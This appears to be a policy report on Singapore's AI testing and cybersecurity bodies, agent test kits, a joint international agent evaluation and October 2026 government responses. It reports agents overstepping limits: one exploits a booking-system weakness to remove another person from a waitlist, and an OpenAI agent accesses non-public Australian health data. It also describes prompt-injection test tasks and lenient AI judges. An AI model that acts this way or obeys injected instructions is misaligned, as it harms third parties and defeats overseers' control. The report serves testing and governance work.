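IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes AI Verify as a testing framework and toolkit for AI governance. A company that uses it runs technical tests on a model, for instance to see whether the model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another, and documents how it manages the system. Project Moonshot, a newer open-source toolkit for large language models, sends a model a set of prompts or tasks and helps score the responses. Testers can also use it for red teaming, in which they attack a system to find its faults.

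*Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes the AI Verify Foundation as an IMDA subsidiary that sets AI standards with the private sector. In January 2026 the government launched a governance framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, along with a starter kit for testing chatbots and other applications built on language models. IMDA announced a second starter kit, for testing agents, on 14 October. More than 20 companies that deploy or test AI advised on it, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

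The kit for agents has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026): identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. Testers look at everything the agent did during a task, including which tools it used, what information it read and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave an example of why checking the final result is not enough. Someone in Australia told an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only for a booking could have passed the agent.

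Owners who follow CSA's Addendum limit what an agent can reach, and testers can use IMDA's kit to check whether those limits work.

Many companies lack the staff to run such tests themselves, so the foundation started accrediting outside testers. Ng named the first five on the day the kit launched: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation assesses their technical competence, track record and finances. Accreditation lasts a year and covers specific kinds of testing, so a bank has to check that a firm's accreditation fits the system it wants tested.

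### The Digital Trust Centre and the AI Safety Institute

Nanyang Technological University (NTU) hosts the Digital Trust Centre (DTC). IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund it with a grant of $50 million over five years from October 2022, according to the DTC's *About Us*. The centre originally studied "trust technologies", such as methods for analysing data without exposing the people in it. It funds university research, helps companies turn the results into products and plans to train 100 researchers and engineers.

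IMDA made the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) Singapore's AI Safety Institute on 22 May 2024 (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). As lead agency, IMDA develops policy and deals with other governments, while the DTC does the technical work in partnership with it. The institute's first areas of interest were testing, safe model design, content assurance and governance. Singapore AISI's *About Us* now emphasises tests across languages and cultures and tests of agents, and also lists research on social effects such as emotional dependency on AI.

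The institute tests AI with counterparts abroad. It has worked with Japan on translating local safety benchmarks and with Canada on testing whether AI judges are consistent across languages. It also belongs to an international network of such institutes, which has published three joint tests: a pilot in November 2024, a multilingual and cybersecurity exercise in February 2025, and an exercise on agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later joint test.

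### The joint test of agents

The exercise on agents had nine participants: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The UK led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe Singapore's part in detail in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Their main aim was to learn how to test agents, and the scores were secondary.

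The test used three kinds of task. The team took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote some new ones on fraud. Participants translated them from English into eight other languages, with 156 tasks per language. Singapore then ran the tasks on Moonshot with two models acting as agents. The agents' tools were simulated, so no money moved when an agent agreed to send stolen funds.

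| Kind of task | Example | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | Retrieve someone else's chat history | The agent refuses outright |
| A harmless request, with a malicious instruction in the material | A file contains an order to send the user's money to a third party | The agent does not carry out the malicious instruction, and does not refuse the user's own request |
| A harmless request that is vague or risky | Post the tweets in a file, one of which contains a password | The agent finishes without doing harm, or asks for clarification |

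Human annotators read the full record of each attempt and marked the attempt as a pass or a fail. Two other models judged the same records so the team could compare AI judgments with human ones.

The larger agent, a closed model, passed about 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller, open-weight agent averaged about 23%. In the network's previous exercise, which used conversations instead of tools, pass rates were around 99% in some categories. The team cautions that the two exercises used different models and topics, but the gap is so large that agents are probably harder to make safe than chatbots.

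The smaller agent's 77% failure rate includes harmless requests that it refused and tasks where it could not use the tools, as well as cases where it did harm. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed in execution. Some passes are also doubtful. In several tasks, an agent passed when it copied a malicious instruction from a web page as ordinary text instead of following it, but a more realistic attack might have worked. The team ran each combination of model and language only once.

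Seah and colleagues found that the better of the two AI judges disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other disagreed on 23% to 41%. The judges usually erred by being too lenient. In one task, the user told the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the judges classed the request as harmless. They also tended to pass an agent that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the annotators had marked as a fail.

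### One chatbot, three kinds of work

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions and can refund card fees. Following CSA's controls, the bank would protect it from attack by checking where the chatbot's documents and model came from, filtering inputs for prompt injection, and giving it access only to the logged-in customer's account.

The bank or an accredited tester would then use IMDA's kits to check how the chatbot behaves, including whether it refunds fees that the bank's policy does not cover and whether it answers questions about interest rates correctly. Most of these faults can occur without an attacker.

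The institute studies whether the tests themselves are sound. If the bank runs 200 test conversations and has a model judge them, a person would disagree with the model on between 30 and 82 of them, at the rates found in the joint exercise. The bank's own figure could be much lower, since its tasks and judge would differ, but it won't know until its staff mark a sample by hand.

Singapore has four official languages, and a bank there may well have customers who write in any of them. The joint exercise covered English and Mandarin Chinese but not Malay or Tamil. Its results varied by language in no consistent pattern, so the bank cannot assume that a chatbot that is safe in English is also safe in Tamil.

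A test by the Singapore and Korean institutes comes closer to the bank's case. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 12 routine office and customer-service tasks, including processing refunds according to company policy. Nobody attacked the agents. Another model played the user and gave details only when the agent asked for them. The agents worked with realistic databases, files and email, which also contained material unrelated to the task.

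Baek and colleagues scored correctness separately from safety, using between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task. They asked the judge factual questions, such as whether the agent had put an API key in an email, because these leave less room for interpretation than asking whether it had disclosed anything sensitive. They also counted how often an agent never reached the risky step, because an agent that fails before it sends any email leaks nothing and would look careful if safety were the only score.

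None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task but read more than they needed or sent information to the wrong people. The bank's chatbot could likewise open a customer's whole history to refund one fee. As with Wong's intern, the request is genuine, so limiting access would help more than an injection filter.

### Where the bodies overlap

CSA distinguishes AI safety from AI security, but in practice the agencies' work overlaps. According to CSA's *AI Agents*, CSA and IMDA have run a sandbox, a controlled trial of AI agents, with GovTech and Google. CSA and Google also held a tabletop exercise in October 2026, in which policymakers, infrastructure operators and AI safety experts discussed the risks of autonomous agents and possible safeguards.

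All the bodies are involved in red teaming. CSA recommends it before deployment and has worked with AI Singapore, a national research programme, on a challenge for safe and secure language models. Moonshot supports it, and Singapore AISI holds red-teaming challenges. Although AISI is a safety institute, its lessons from one challenge included security problems in generative AI applications, namely inconsistent security behaviour and inadequate protection across languages.

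Some firms also work with both CSA and IMDA. Resaro, one of the five accredited testers, worked with CSA to write the 2024 discussion paper on securing AI. Because of the overlap, a bank can use a single red-teaming exercise to produce evidence for both CSA's checklist and IMDA's kit, but it has to work out for itself how the documents fit together.

### The binding rules for critical infrastructure

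None of the testing kits or CSA's AI documents forces the bank to do anything. If it owns critical information infrastructure, however, it must follow the Cybersecurity Code of Practice, which the government tightened in July 2026. Lee (2026), in *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats*, reported the main changes for owners in 11 sectors, from banking and healthcare to water:

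- The entire board is now accountable for cybersecurity. Previously an owner needed only one board member who understood the risks.
- The board must keep a written framework for cyber resilience, covering how much risk the organisation accepts and how it would recover, and review it at least once a year.
- Owners will have to use a detection tool that a Ministry of Defence centre developed. It is already running in selected systems, and the government is planning a wider rollout.
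- By the end of 2027, owners must obtain level 5 of the Cyber Trust mark, CSA's top cybersecurity certificate, for the systems that support their business but are not themselves critical infrastructure.

Most of this is meant to defend against attackers, including those who use AI to find weaknesses faster. The detection tool came after UNC3886, a state-sponsored espionage group, broke into Singapore's four major telecoms companies. Lee's report does not mention the Guidelines or any rule specifically for AI systems.

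The Cyber Trust mark, by contrast, has included mandatory AI security requirements since 2025, according to CSA's June 2026 review of cyber threats (CSA, 2026). Infrastructure owners have until the end of 2027 to obtain this certification, so some AI security will indirectly become compulsory for them. The requirements would probably cover a bank's customer chatbot, because it supports the business without being critical infrastructure. CSA did not say whether it took the requirements from the Guidelines, so a bank that has completed the Companion Guide's checklist cannot assume that it will pass.

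Elsewhere in the June review, CSA did mention the Guidelines and the Companion Guide as resources for organisations whose AI systems are becoming "attractive targets". For agents, it cited its October 2025 discussion paper. It did not mention the Addendum, which it had published 13 days before the review.

A further binding code, on cloud services, was due later in 2026. It will require infrastructure owners to ensure that their cloud providers have adequate safeguards, and CSA is writing guides to it with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The code could affect AI, since an owner that runs a model in a critical system on the cloud would have to follow it. CSA did not announce the code in its press releases from mid-October to mid-November.

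### The strategy, the task force and the Australian breach

The government's other steps in October 2026 created no new legal duties. They mostly concern attacks that involve AI and do little to protect AI systems.

| Step | What it does | Protects AI systems, or defends against AI-enabled attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in Parliament, 6 and 7 October | Ministers say they are reviewing rules for agents and for reporting incidents | Both |
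| Request to AI companies, 13 October | Asks for immediate transparency and early warning of incidents | Defends against attacks, including unintended ones by agents |
| Cybersecurity Strategy 2026, 13 October | Sets national priorities for cyber defence | Mainly defends against attacks |
| Task force for the infocomm and media sector, 14 October | Will publish practical guidance in the first half of 2027 | Defends against attacks |

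AsiaOne's accounts of the task force and the parliamentary answers do not mention the Guidelines, and neither does the short summary of the strategy in CSA's *Press Releases*. The strategy itself may cite them.

Under the strategy, CSA will expand its National Cybersecurity Command Centre, which detects threats and coordinates the response to major incidents. A new national service will block access to malware and phishing sites from 2027. The government also intends to use the "best available" AI models for defence, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026). In CSA's terms, this makes AI a tool as well as a threat. The defensive models will also need protection, and the Guidelines would apply to them as they would to a chatbot.

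IMDA's Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce has more than 20 members from telecoms, media, cybersecurity and AI. It will look at how the sector can respond to faster attacks, fix weaknesses in critical systems and share information on new techniques.

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government health system. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian authorities weeks later. After this incident, MPs in Singapore asked how their government was assessing and managing the risks of agents. Teo replied in writing that no Singapore government agency had received a report of a cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026). This is only modest reassurance, because the Australian authorities had no such report either until OpenAI told them,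 and a victim may not be able to distinguish an agent from a human intruder.

The breach does not fit CSA's three labels well, because the agent was not the target and no criminal was using it to carry out an attack. The Australian government faced an intrusion like any other, which ordinary defences had to stop, while OpenAI had failed to control its own agent, which is closer to the rogue actions in CSA's Addendum.

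Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the risks of agents were "extensions of existing challenges". An MP asked whether AI developers had to notify the authorities promptly of incidents. Tan welcomed companies that take responsibility but said that Singapore "cannot just wait for other people to tell us that they are hacking us". He added that the government would keep its reporting rules under review, and that organisations in Singapore, especially those that run critical infrastructure, were responsible for protecting themselves.

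Tan also warned organisations about employees' use of AI. At Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singaporean food company, an employee had used an AI-generated script to send emails, which exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers. The leak involved no attacker or autonomous agent, and it resembles the routine leaks in the Singapore–Korea test.

A week later K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, raised early warning in meetings with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. His main request was that governments should know "exactly what has happened in real time", according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). Shanmugam acknowledged that countries depend on these companies for technology and have to work with them. He said the companies showed "an attitude of cooperation", according to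 CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026).
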